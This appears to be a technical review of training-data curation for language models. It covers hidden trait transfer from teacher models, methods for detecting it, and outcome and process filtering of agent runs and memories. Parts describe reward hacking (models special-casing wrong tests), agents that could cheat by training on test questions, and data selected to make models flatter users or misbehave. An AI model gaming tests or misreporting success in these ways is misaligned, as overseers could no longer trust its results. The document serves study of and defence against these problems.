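Two teams have now produced the effect without LoRA, so the claim that LoRA causes it is too strong. But Nief and colleagues were right that full fine-tuning on 10,000 lists produces little of the effect, and the reply contains no objection to their finding about prompts. This complicates checking data, because the same dataset can be harmless in one training run and pass on a strong trait in another.

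### Transfer between different base models

Cloud's team found no transfer when teacher and student came from different base models. Tang and colleagues searched more thoroughly, using thousands of training runs on number lists, and counted the students that showed more of the trait than every control student.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
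|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Far more students passed this test than chance would explain, so a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. Most gains are small, though, and the medians exclude failed runs. One student with different starting parameters and data order still gained 61 points. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of letter counting from a Qwen teacher to a Nemotron student. The Nemotron model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although it reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

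In an experiment called *phantom transfer*, Draganov and colleagues had teacher models that favoured a particular country, religion or politician answer everyday instructions in ordinary prose. A judge that knew what to look for removed answers that mentioned the favourite, but models from other families trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. Feng and colleagues report that later researchers could often identify the preference by reading the data. The filter therefore failed at least partly because it let through answers it should have removed, which a better judge might catch.

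Students that learn from the teacher's probabilities are also more likely to pick up its traits. When Tang and colleagues trained students this way, the trait transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. The teacher gives some probability to the word "bear" even where the text never mentions one, and filtering the text doesn't change those probabilities. Removing animal names from the training signal sharply reduced the transfer. Using a teacher from another model family therefore reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and helps most when the student sees only the text.

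### Correct answers written under a bad prompt

A filter that checks that every answer is right can also let through a tendency to get answers the wrong way. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) studied *reward hacking*, which means gaming the score instead of doing the task. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A test might require a program to return 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by treating that input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

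In one experiment, researchers had a model generate solutions under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. The model hacked the tests 28% of the time. The researchers used a judge to filter out the hacks, then read the remaining solutions themselves and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They then trained the model on the 146 honest solutions that remained, without the system prompt.

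The trained model hacked more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When the researchers left the system prompt in place during training, the same honest solutions made it hack less. So the increase came from training on these solutions without the system prompt that had led the model to write them.

Unlike the number lists, this data contained visible clues. Half of the reasoning before the honest solutions mentioned the test cases, and 32% expressed an intention to pass them. The data also affected other models. GPT-4o hacked more after training on it, while GPT-4.1, which already hacked often, hacked less, though still more than after training with the prompt left in. The researchers conclude that the effect isn't purely subliminal. They had not tried training on the programs without the reasoning, which would show how much the reasoning contributes. A verifier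 that selects agent runs by their final result would have accepted all 146.

### Detection without reading the content

An auditor can examine how training on a dataset would change a model, instead of examining what the dataset contains. One way is to use gradients, as LESS does to score examples. Hadley and Gultepe calculated how a model's internal activity would have to change for the model to better predict a set of number lists, and averaged this change over the data. They compared the average with directions in the model's activity that represented particular animals.

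The average gradient pointed toward the right animal in Gemma and, less clearly, in Llama. But this worked only when the researchers had biased the teacher with a *steering vector*, a fixed push to its internal activity, and not when they had prompted it. The model's activity while reading the lists revealed nothing for either kind of teacher. The gradient method takes little compute because nobody has to train a student, but the auditor needs a list of suspected traits. Hadley and Gultepe say they would probably have missed the traits without knowing the animal directions beforehand.

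Another approach is to compare a model's activity before and after training. For students of steered teachers, Hadley and Gultepe could identify the trait directly, since the words most strongly linked to the change included "Cats" and "CAT". For students of prompted teachers, the words were mostly unrelated to the trait, although the preference had transferred at least as well. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found a trace in students of prompted teachers. The average change in the students' activity had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with the change that the system prompt caused in the teacher. However, much of that similarity was common to all the traits, and finding it required the teacher's prompt. The auditor also has to train the student first, so this check can stop a release but comes too late to avoid the training run.

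Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, doesn't require a list of candidate traits. It searches for the system prompt that best explains the data. First it fits a *soft prompt*, a set of adjustable numbers that replaces the system prompt's words. Then it has the model put this prompt into words and builds a description sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the dataset. The description named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. An earlier method that also puts a soft prompt into words succeeded in 17, and seven standard search methods never succeeded. SALVE sometimes found a trait that the student had failed to learn, which is useful because transfer depends so much on the training settings.

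With its default settings, the search tries up to 768 descriptions and tests each on 256 examples, or nearly 200,000 readings at most. Training a student for three passes over 10,000 lists takes 30,000 readings, though each requires more compute. All the animal datasets came from a single prompted teacher. If the data came from many sources, the prompt that best explains it might describe something quite different.

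Egan and colleagues look for what several datasets from one teacher have in common. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the same base model separately on each dataset and records how the parameters change. A trait should push every copy by a similar amount, while useful skills should vary with the task. Suppose training on three datasets moves the parameters by 1.05, 0.90 and 1.05 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of a skill. The method weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance:

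| Direction | Mean | Variance | Mean / variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1 | 0.005 | 200 |
| Skill | 6 | 10.7 | 0.56 |

The skill has the larger average effect, but the trait dominates the result. This division works here because the two vary independently. The researchers can then amplify the direction they found and see what the model talks about. When they amplified it enough, the model brought up the animal in answers to questions such as the capital of France. Removing the direction removed the preference and barely reduced performance on the tasks.

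In the tests, each estimate used nine fine-tuned copies of the model. The method returns a direction even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret it. It also assumes that the trait transfers about equally through every dataset, and the team's own result for whales and giraffes casts some doubt on that assumption. The team tested the method on one model with rank-8 LoRA, and only on animal preferences.

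### Records of which model wrote the data

Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits, though they did not try this. Keeping such records takes little effort when a developer generates its own data, and the developer could use them to avoid teachers that share the student's base model. Text collected from the web usually lacks this information.

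The reward-hacking experiment shows that the record should include the prompt as well as the model. GPT-4o-mini wrote its honest solutions under an instruction that no longer appeared in the training data, so a developer who knew only the model's name would have had no reason to suspect those solutions.

Testing the teacher also has limits. To discover the French-speaking teacher's trait, a tester would have to think of asking it a question that contained a woman's name. And in one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, teachers with about equally strong preferences passed them on to quite different degrees, depending on where the preference appeared in the documents they had learned it from.

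Selection can also add a trait to text that no biased model wrote. Aden-Ali and colleagues start with existing preference data and score each pair of answers by how much a system prompt *s* would make a model favour the chosen answer over the rejected one:

*w* = log(ratio with *s*) − log(ratio without *s*),

where the ratio is the probability of the chosen answer divided by that of the rejected one. If the chosen answer is normally twice as likely as the rejected one, and three times as likely under a prompt to love owls, then *w* is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. Training on the highest-scoring pairs can give a student the trait in the prompt. Hu and colleagues used this method to pick subsets of a public dataset that made models flatter users or behave badly, and SALVE recovered descriptions of those traits. A record of authorship would show nothing unusual about these subsets, so it also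 needs to say which model chose the examples and under what instructions.

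## Choosing which agent runs to train on

To train an agent, developers often record a stronger model at work and have a student imitate it. The usual procedure is:

1. Assemble tasks that come with files, tools and a verifier to check the result.
2. Have the teacher attempt each task, often more than once, and save every run in full.
3. Keep the runs that the verifier accepts.
4. Fine-tune the student to predict the teacher's reasoning and actions. The output of each command stays in the text as context, but the student doesn't learn to predict it.

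Step 3 is *outcome filtering*, which needs few resources but reduces a run of fifty steps to a single yes or no. It keeps a run in which the agent tried random fixes until one worked. It also drops a run in which the agent found the cause of the fault but ran out of time to fix it, though a student might learn more from that run than from the first. *Process filtering* therefore examines the steps themselves for problems such as invalid commands, claims of success that the output contradicts, the same failing command repeated many times, and errors that the agent never deals with.

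### Instructions for a process filter

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the full instructions for its process filter. The teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted 1,535 long command-line tasks twice each. GPT-5.6-luna then read each full run and marked it "keep" or "drop" without access to the verifier's result. The table summarises its criteria.

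| Question | Acceptable | Grounds for dropping the run |
|---|---|---|
| Is the run valid? | A few malformed commands, if the agent notices and recovers | Garbled or cut-off records, leaked answers, tampering with the system's internal state |
| Does feedback guide the agent? | Failed attempts that rule out an idea or reveal a cause | Ignoring errors, repeating useless commands, holding on to a wrong conclusion |
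| Is there anything to learn over many steps? | Gathering evidence, building, testing and revising | Little beyond waiting, mechanical loops or one obvious edit |

The reviewer had to cite two to four pieces of evidence from each run. A plan in the agent's reasoning did not count as evidence that the agent had carried it out. The instructions also included the rule "Do not assign DROP solely because the task was not completed."

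This filter kept 2,852 of 3,070 runs, or 93%. On a sample of 100 tasks, the teacher had passed only half. If that rate holds for the whole collection, at least about 1,300 of the kept runs were failures, because the filter dropped only 218 runs. Training on the kept runs raised the score of a student with 27 billion parameters from 41.6% to 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. A training set with many failed runs can evidently still be useful. But the filter may have contributed little to this gain, since it removed so few runs, and the main experiments include no student trained on all 3,070 runs or on successes alone.

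*Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter filter on office and software tasks in which a simulated user can change the request partway through. To pass, a run needed a complete record and a result that the verifier accepted. The filter rejected runs with unsupported claims of success, but it allowed tool errors if the agent recovered from them. It kept 24,732 of 77,729 runs, or 32%.

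A process filter can also give scores. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, had Claude Opus 4.8 score each step from 0 to 1 on how well it served the goal (*g*), how efficient it was (*e*), how well it used the available information (*i*) and whether the agent checked its results (*v*). The score for the step is

*g* × (0.4*e* + 0.4*i* + 0.2*v*),

and the score for the run is the average over its steps. Because *g* multiplies everything else, a step that pursues an irrelevant goal scores close to zero however efficiently the agent carries it out. One run reached a correct result after eight steps of irrelevant searching, and its process score was only 0.38.

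### Comparisons of students trained on different runs

Wu and colleagues collected about 20,000 runs by several strong models on three existing sets of agent tasks. They trained one group of student models on 5,000 random successful runs, and another on the 5,000 successful runs with the highest process scores. They tested the students on 229 new tasks, with three attempts at each. The table shows how many tasks each student passed at least once.

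| Student | Untrained | Random successes | Highest process scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 26 | 34 | 44 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 44 | 57 | 73 |
| Qwen3, 80 billion | 52 | 67 | 86 |

These figures are almost certainly counts of tasks, though the paper doesn't label the units. If they were percentages, the largest student would beat every frontier model in the study, including Claude Opus 4.7 at 76.4%, despite much lower average scores. As task counts, the gains of 10, 16 and 19 over random successes amount to about 4, 7 and 8 percentage points.

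Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, trained agents to do a machine-learning engineer's job. Each agent had a small base model and several hours to raise the model's score on a target test by finding data and training the model on it. A behaviour filter dropped runs in which the agent showed known bad habits, such as trying one training recipe after another without looking at what went wrong. An outcome filter dropped runs that ended without a measurable improvement. The researchers also removed runs in which they detected cheating.

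These filters were compared by training the same 35-billion-parameter agent on differently filtered data. In the table, 0 means the agent did not improve the small model, and 100 means the resulting model matched the developer's own fine-tuned version.

| Filter | AIME 2025 (hard maths) | BFCL (tool use) | GSM8K (school maths) | HumanEval (coding) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.0 | 46.2 | 47.5 | 28.9 | 30.7 |
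| Outcome only | 4.1 | 32.6 | 39.9 | 27.9 | 26.1 |
| Both | 0.0 | 95.1 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 53.3 |

The untrained agent averaged 5.8. Using both filters seems far better than using either alone, but each column covers only three small models. More than half of the advantage of using both over the behaviour filter alone comes from BFCL. The number of small models that improved at all rose much less. Of twelve, seven improved with the behaviour filter, eight with the outcome filter and nine with both.

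Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, found almost no benefit from outcome filtering on one task. Their runs were unusual in that the student, a 9-billion-parameter model, attempted each task itself while GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed every action before it took effect. The reviewer used notes about good procedure for that kind of task to decide whether to let the action through or replace it.

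On spreadsheet tasks, a student trained on all 691 usable runs scored 43.0%, and one trained on only the 487 runs that passed the filter scored 44.0%. The test had 100 tasks, so the difference is one task. Training on the filtered runs with three different random seeds gave 43%, 44% and 49%, a wider spread than the apparent gain from filtering.

On a chemistry task, where the agent must work out which ingredients would produce a given molecule, the team got better results by training on both failed and successful runs than by training on successful runs alone. They do not report the size of the difference.

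### Why the results differ

Wu and colleagues tested process filtering by comparing two sets of successful runs, while Ye and colleagues tested outcome filtering by comparing successful runs with all runs. Choosing among successful runs by process may help a lot, while removing failed runs may help very little. In RSI-Dojo, adding an outcome filter to a behaviour filter raised the average by 23 points, which is harder to reconcile with *Harness-Zero*.

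The most plausible explanation is that the pools differed in quality. In the spreadsheet experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol had already corrected the student step by step, and 81% of the collected runs succeeded. Even the failed runs probably contained mostly sensible actions. The RSI-Dojo agents worked for up to five hours without a reviewer to correct each step. In a sample of 100 early runs, only 42 passed the filters. That rose to 56 after the team gave the agents extra guidance about common mistakes. A failed run from this pool could contain hours of unproductive work, so removing it from the student's training data should matter more.

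The number of runs left after filtering also matters. The unfiltered spreadsheet set had 691 runs, 42% more than the filtered set's 487, and the extra runs could have made up for the set's lower quality. Training on 487 runs drawn at random from the unfiltered set would separate the effects of quantity and quality. The potential loss was greater in chemistry, where the team had collected one run for each of 500 tasks and 203 runs failed, so keeping only successes would have removed 203 tasks from the data.

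The verifier may also have wrongly rejected some of the chemistry runs. It compares the agent's answer with one recorded answer, but chemists can often make a molecule in more than one way. A run could therefore fail even if the agent followed a sound procedure and proposed a workable reaction.

Both sets in *ClawTrack* had 5,000 runs, so quantity can't explain its result. For RSI-Dojo, Gao and colleagues don't give the sizes of the two single-filter sets. If each set contained every run that passed its filter, both were larger than the doubly filtered set, and the extra runs did harm. If the team matched the sizes, the result shows only that the doubly filtered runs were better on average.

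*ClawTrack* has a different weakness, because the grader that chose the training data also helped mark the test. To pass a task, a student needed a task score of at least 0.75 and a process score of at least 0.60. A student could therefore pass more tasks by learning habits that the grader rewards, without completing more of the work. The task score alone gives a fairer comparison.

| Student | Gain in task score, random successes | Gain in task score, highest process scores |
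|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 30 billion | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 80 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Each gain is relative to the untrained model. Training on the process-filtered runs produced about three times the gain of training on randomly chosen successful runs, so the shared grader doesn't explain the whole result. But a model judge also contributes to the task score, and it may favor some of the same behavior.

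The mix of tasks is another possible cause. Some of the training runs came from a benchmark called WildClawBench, and the team adapted some of the test tasks from it. If WildClawBench runs tended to get high process scores, the filtered training set contained more tasks that resembled the test. Drawing the random successes from each source in the same proportions as the filtered runs would rule this out.

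RSI-Dojo doesn't have the shared-grader problem. It scores the agent by how well the small model answers maths, coding and tool-use questions, and the behaviour filter doesn't mark those answers.

The best runs to train on may also depend on the student model. After removing invalid and failed runs, *Cowork-Gym* measured how surprising each remaining run was to the student, using the student's average loss per token. It then kept the middle 70% of runs within each of ten length groups, dropping the most predictable and the most surprising. On PawBench, a test of office-style work, the pass rate of a 27-billion-parameter student rose from 39.1% to 43.0%. Students of two other sizes also improved. A related measure, which also considers how highly the student ranks each token the teacher chose, did better than loss alone on PawBench for the 27-billion and 35-billion students but worse for the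 smallest. *Cowork-Gym* did not test a random 70% of the runs for comparison, so part of the benefit could come from training on less data.

### Losing examples of repair

A student model will make mistakes that its teacher would not, so it must be able to recover from them. If it makes an error in 2% of its steps, it has a 66% chance of making at least one over 53 steps, about the average length of the command-line runs above. A filter that accepts only runs without errors removes every example of recovery from the training data. It would drop the coding run that Luo and colleagues use as their example, because the agent makes a bad change before undoing it.

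Ye and colleagues found signs of this problem in student models trained on runs that GPT-5.6 Sol had completed alone. They counted how often each student repeated the same command at least five times during a test. AppWorld is a set of tasks involving several simulated phone and web applications.

| Source of the training runs | Spreadsheet score | AppWorld score | Spreadsheet runs with a loop | AppWorld runs with a loop |
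|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 20.0% | 32.1% | 13.0% | 20.8% |
| Student, reviewed without notes | 28.0% | 48.2% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Student, reviewed with notes | 44.0% | 58.9% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The untrained student scored 31.0% on spreadsheets, so imitating the teacher made it worse. The researchers think a strong teacher rarely gets into the situations where a small student gets stuck. They instructed their reviewer to let recoverable mistakes through if the student was likely to notice and fix them. But the teacher's runs also differ from the student's in style and difficulty, which could make the trained student loop even if those runs contained plenty of repairs. A more direct test would take runs from a single source and compare a student trained only on runs without repaired mistakes with one trained on an equal number of unfiltered runs.

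Training the student on its own successful runs is not a reliable substitute. The team also had the student attempt tasks without a reviewer, gave it twice as many attempts, and trained it on the runs that passed. This raised its AppWorld score from 26.8% to 50.0%, but its spreadsheet score stayed at 31.0% despite 713 successful runs to learn from. Ye and colleagues suggest that such runs mostly reinforce what the student can already do.

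A process score can penalise repair even when its designers want to allow it. The grader in *ClawTrack* considers the stage of the task, so it doesn't require early exploration to include the checks that belong at the end, but it still averages the scores of all the steps. Suppose a run has 20 steps, of which 15 score 0.8 and 5 score 0.2 because the agent is following a wrong idea. The average is 0.65, the minimum for the training set. If 6 of the 20 steps score 0.2 instead, the average falls to 0.62 and the filter drops the run, however well the agent recovered. Student models trained on the filtered runs still did better, so any harm from losing repairs in that pool was smaller than the filter's benefit. Counting the runs that contain a repaired error before and after filtering would show how many were lost.

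Outcome filters also tend to remove long runs, so the student trains on fewer examples of extended work. Based on the figures in *Cowork-Gym*, about 21% of the original runs had more than 20 steps with tool calls, but only 14% of the accepted runs did. The filter passed roughly one in five of the long runs and one in three of the others. Long runs may simply fail more often, because harder tasks take longer and stuck agents keep trying.

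The same thing happens with difficult subjects. If a teacher attempts equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, hard tasks make up half of all runs but only a tenth of the successful ones. In RSI-Dojo, runs on hard mathematics rarely produced an improvement, so the outcome filter removed most of them. Gao and colleagues attribute their agent's poor performance on AIME 2025 to this. Their comparison supports that explanation only weakly, because the agent trained with the behaviour filter alone also scored zero on the test. Keeping unsuccessful runs on hard mathematics may not be enough if none of them shows an approach that works.

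A developer who wants to train on a repair but not the mistake it fixes could keep the run and use loss masking to exclude only the mistaken step. Rathi and Radford used loss masking on medical tokens, and Gao and colleagues already mask individual tool calls that they can't convert to the student's format.

### Runs that pass without solving the task

A verifier can also make wrong admissions, as the targeted test in the coding example would. How much damage such errors do to a training set depends on how often the teacher succeeds. Let *s* be the share of runs that truly solve the task and *b* the share of unsuccessful runs that the verifier accepts anyway. If the verifier accepts every real solution, the false successes make up

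*b*(1 − *s*) / (*s* + *b*(1 − *s*))

of the accepted runs. With *b* at 10%, they make up 2% when the teacher solves four-fifths of the tasks, 13% when it solves two-fifths, and 66% when it solves one in twenty. The same verifier is therefore much less reliable on hard tasks. The filter leaves few examples of those tasks, and many of the ones it leaves are wrong.

Repeated attempts make this worse. If a teacher fails a task eight times, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing the verifier, there is a 57% chance that at least one will pass. A developer who keeps one passing run per task would then have a wrong example for more than half of the tasks the teacher can't do.

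Cheating is an especially damaging kind of false success. An RSI-Dojo agent has to raise a small model's test score, and it could do that very well by training the model on the test questions. If this went undetected, the run would pass the outcome filter as a great success, so the team needs a separate check on how the agent obtained its improvement.

A run can produce a correct result, pass the verifier and still teach a model little. In the TerminalHorizon project, Zou, Ma and colleagues had an independent agent try out draft tasks before they collected training data. One draft task was to calibrate radio-telescope measurements, but the supplied tool already contained routines for the numerical fitting, so the agent passed by running them. After the team removed those routines, the next agent had to write its own fitting program, study the remaining errors and revise its model. In another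 task, which involved recovering a messaging service, the team rebuilt the set-up five times. In some earlier versions the fault did not affect the application, so agents passed without doing the recovery work that the team wanted to record.

In chemistry experiments, Ye and colleagues showed that a high pass rate can mean very little. They varied the information available to the reviewer while it corrected the student. For each variation, they kept all 500 runs and trained a new student on them.

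| Source of the training runs | Training runs that passed | Trained student's test score |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 52.0% | 12% |
| Student, reviewed without notes | 44.2% | 11% |
| Student, reviewed with the correct answer | 98.6% | 15% |
| Student, reviewed with notes on procedure | 59.4% | 30% |

The untrained student scored 12%. A reviewer with access to the answer could steer almost every run to success, but the student learned little from those runs that it could use without the reviewer. An outcome filter would have accepted nearly all of them and removed two-fifths of the runs that improved the student most.

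Wu and colleagues call a correct result with a poor process a "lucky pass", and report that their double threshold filters out 21.2% of them. The wording is ambiguous, but it probably means that about a fifth of the runs with acceptable results had process scores below the threshold. The figure doesn't measure how often the verifier wrongly accepts a run, because an agent that takes unnecessary steps before finding the right answer has still solved the task.

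Developers can test a verifier before relying on it. In *Cowork-Gym*, one agent builds each task and another writes the verifier in a separate workspace. The verifier must then accept a correct solution and reject untouched, incomplete or malformed files. These checks should catch a verifier that accepts almost anything, but are less likely to catch one that accepts a plausible but wrong answer, such as a report with the right headings and one miscalculated total.

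Finding those errors requires stronger evidence than the original verifier used, such as additional tests or a human review of a random sample of accepted runs. To measure how the errors affect training, a developer could train one student on runs from the original set and another on the same number of runs from the set with false successes removed. The filter comparisons above all used the verifier's decisions without checking them, so some of the runs they counted as successful may have failed. Some of the benefit of process filtering in *ClawTrack* could come from removing false successes, because a grader that reads every step may notice one that a check of the final result missed.

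## Written lessons from past runs: ReasoningBank and its re-tests

Developers can also use past runs without training on them. They save the runs in a *memory*, and when a new task arrives, a program finds the most similar saved runs and puts them in the agent's prompt, either whole or condensed into lessons. Unlike a training set, which stays fixed while a student learns from it, a memory grows as the agent works. If the agent copies a mistake from a saved run, the memory may store the new run too.

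### Four rules for storing whole runs

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared rules for deciding which new runs to add to an agent's memory. They tested three agents built on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, another plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and a third identifies attacks in network traffic. Each started with 100 or 180 examples and then worked through at least 1,200 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

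| Rule for new runs | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add none | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add all | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add those a model judge accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add those that match the true answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The paper calls the last rule human evaluation, but the researchers simulated it by comparing each result with the known answer.

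In driving, filtering with a model judge did worse than adding nothing. The judge's memory ended up almost the same size as the one filtered by true answers (1,161 runs against 1,178), so size alone doesn't explain the result. But the judge admitted about 980 new runs, while the agent succeeded on only about 740 tasks, so at least 24% of the admitted runs must have been failures.

By the same calculation, at least 58% of the runs admitted for hospital records were wrong, yet accuracy nearly doubled compared with adding none. The "judge" was only the agent's own signal that it had finished, so the filter mostly removed runs that never reached an answer, which may have been the most harmful ones to copy. The 100 starting examples may also have matched few of the questions, so that even a flawed run on a similar question was useful.

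The researchers don't report repeated runs, so differences of a point or less for network attacks mean little. The gaps for the other two agents are probably too large to be chance.

### How a stored mistake spreads

The admission rule matters because agents copy what they retrieve. Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helps when the stored run is right, but an agent that retrieves a wrong run tends to repeat the error, and a loose admission rule then stores the error again. The researchers call this *error propagation*.

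To measure it in the driving agent, they replaced the path in each retrieved example with the true path. The agent immediately did better. The gap between the real memory and this corrected one widened as the agent did more tasks with the add-all rule and the model judge, but closed with the check against true answers. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop in agents that score their own runs. These agents store wrong runs with inflated scores, and retrieval then amplifies the mistake.

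Deleting bad runs later can repair some of the damage, but only with a reliable check. Xiong and colleagues deleted stored runs that had been retrieved at least five times if the tasks that used them had gone badly on average. When they scored those tasks against true answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% for hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% for network attacks. When they used the model judge's scores instead, the judge, which had already admitted bad runs, also caused good ones to be deleted. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1% for network attacks and from 37.0% to 34.0% in driving.

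A deployed agent has no correct answers to check against, so a real filter would do worse than the best results here, which show how much a perfect filter would help.

### From runs to lessons in ReasoningBank

Whole runs are long and full of details that apply to only one task. In September 2025, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, proposed storing lessons instead. Their method starts with an empty memory and repeats these steps for each task:

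1. A program finds the most similar past task and puts its lessons in the agent's prompt. The prompt tells the agent to consider at each step whether to use them.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A model judge reads the request, the run, the final web page and the agent's reply, and labels the run a success or a failure. The judge is the same model as the agent.
4. The model writes up to three lessons. For a success, its instructions are to work out why the run succeeded. For a failure, they are to work out what went wrong and how to prevent it. Both sets of instructions forbid naming particular websites or requests, so that the lessons will apply more widely.
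5. The program adds the lessons to the memory without removing any old ones.

Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes one that an agent wrote during the paper's own test of the method, after a map website failed to show driving directions. (This is not the team behind *Harness-Zero*.) The lesson's description and content are paraphrased here.

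| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | Use URL or page coordinates as a robust routing fallback |
| Description | When directions won't load, find the coordinates in the page or its address and estimate the route from them |
| Content | Work out the straight-line distance, then multiply by about 1.2 to 1.4 to allow for the roads |

ReasoningBank draws lessons from both successful and failed runs, so its judge doesn't discard any. The judge's most harmful error is to label a failed run a success, because the lessons from that run then present the agent's mistakes as reasons it succeeded.

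Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier method, does discard runs. It keeps only those that the judge calls successful and condenses them into *workflows* of two to five steps. (Longer procedures, or skill files, have a section of their own below.)

### The reported gains

Ouyang and colleagues tested both methods on 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use working copies of a shop, a forum and other websites.

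| Model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

With ReasoningBank, agents also needed fewer steps. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, ReasoningBank raised the share that Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed from 54.0% to 57.4%. In one shopping task, the agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase. Without memory, it looked only at recent orders and gave the wrong date, but with a relevant lesson it opened the full order history.

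Learning from failures seemed to help. On the 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures, a difference of six tasks. The score fell when the model used more lessons, from 49.7% with lessons from one past task to 44.4% with lessons from four, perhaps because some of the lessons conflicted or didn't apply.

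### A test with random judge errors

On the shopping tasks, the judge's labels matched the true results 72.7% of the time. To find out how much its errors matter, Ouyang and colleagues replaced it with simulated judges that were between 50% and 100% accurate. To simulate 90% accuracy, for example, they flipped the true label at random 10% of the time. The agent's success rate was about the same for judges between 70% and 90% accurate, and highest with the true labels. The researchers conclude that ReasoningBank is robust to noise in the judge's labels.

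However, these flips leave out systematic errors, as did the random flips in Rathi and Radford's test of token filters. Suppose an agent has done 100 tasks, 20 each of five kinds. The judge is wrong about every task of one kind, say adding up figures from several pages, and right about the rest. It is still 80% accurate, but all 20 runs of that kind have the wrong label. ReasoningBank retrieves lessons from the most similar past task, so later tasks of that kind would nearly always get lessons based on a wrong label.

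Real judges' errors do vary by type of task. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) compared ReasoningBank's labels with the true results on three WebArena sites, using Gemini 3 Flash as both agent and judge. The last column follows from the paper's error rates and the number of labels of each type.

| Site | "Success" labels that were wrong | "Failure" labels that were wrong | Judge's accuracy |
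|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 52.9% | 40.7% | 53% |
| Shop administration | 42.6% | 40.4% | 59% |
| Forum | 30.2% | 25.3% | 73% |

On the shop site, the judge's accuracy was little better than chance and well below the range in which Ouyang and colleagues found stable results. The two teams used different models and versions of the grading software, which may explain why their accuracy figures for that site differ so much.

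Hajimiri and colleagues think a more capable judge would not solve the problem. The judge receives the agent's reasoning and reply, and sometimes the final page, but not the pages the agent visited earlier. It therefore can't check whether the agent read a price on a page or made it up. This would cause errors mainly on tasks where the answer depends on those earlier pages.

Agent Workflow Memory uses a similar judge. With Gemini 3 Flash, about half the times it wrote a workflow for the shop site, it did so after a run that had actually failed, compared with 11% for the forum. The forum was also the only one of four sites where the method matched the best agent without memory. This fits the idea that wrongly accepting failed runs does harm, though four sites are too few to show a pattern.

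Random flips may also have made so little difference because the model that writes the lessons reads the run itself and could notice what went wrong despite a flipped label. Flipping the labels for whole kinds of task, instead of for random tasks, would show whether systematic errors matter more.

### A re-test with true results

In August 2026, Ye and colleagues re-tested both methods without a model judge. Instead, they gave the benchmark's own verdict on each run to the model that writes the memory, which should have helped. They also used a stronger agent, built on GPT-5-mini, and ran each experiment three times. VisualWebArena is a version of the benchmark in which agents have to interpret images.

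| Method | WebArena, usual order | WebArena, shuffled twice | VisualWebArena, usual order | VisualWebArena, shuffled twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8% | – | 54.9% | – |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1% | 49.1%, 49.8% | 54.5% | 52.4%, 52.9% |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 49.8%, 50.7% | 55.6% | 56.0%, 56.4% |

In the usual task order, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points higher on WebArena than the agent without memory. The p-value was 0.23, meaning that if lessons made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time. Three more runs of each agent reduced the p-value to 0.07, still above the conventional limit of 0.05. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank scored about 4.5 points below the agent without memory.

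Both methods also seemed to make results less consistent. Scores varied more between runs with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons (two methods on twelve groups of tasks), less in five and by the same amount in two. For map tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs rose from 2.8 points without memory to 8.3 with ReasoningBank. A chance event early on, such as a lucky guess, could explain this if it produces a lesson that affects many later tasks.

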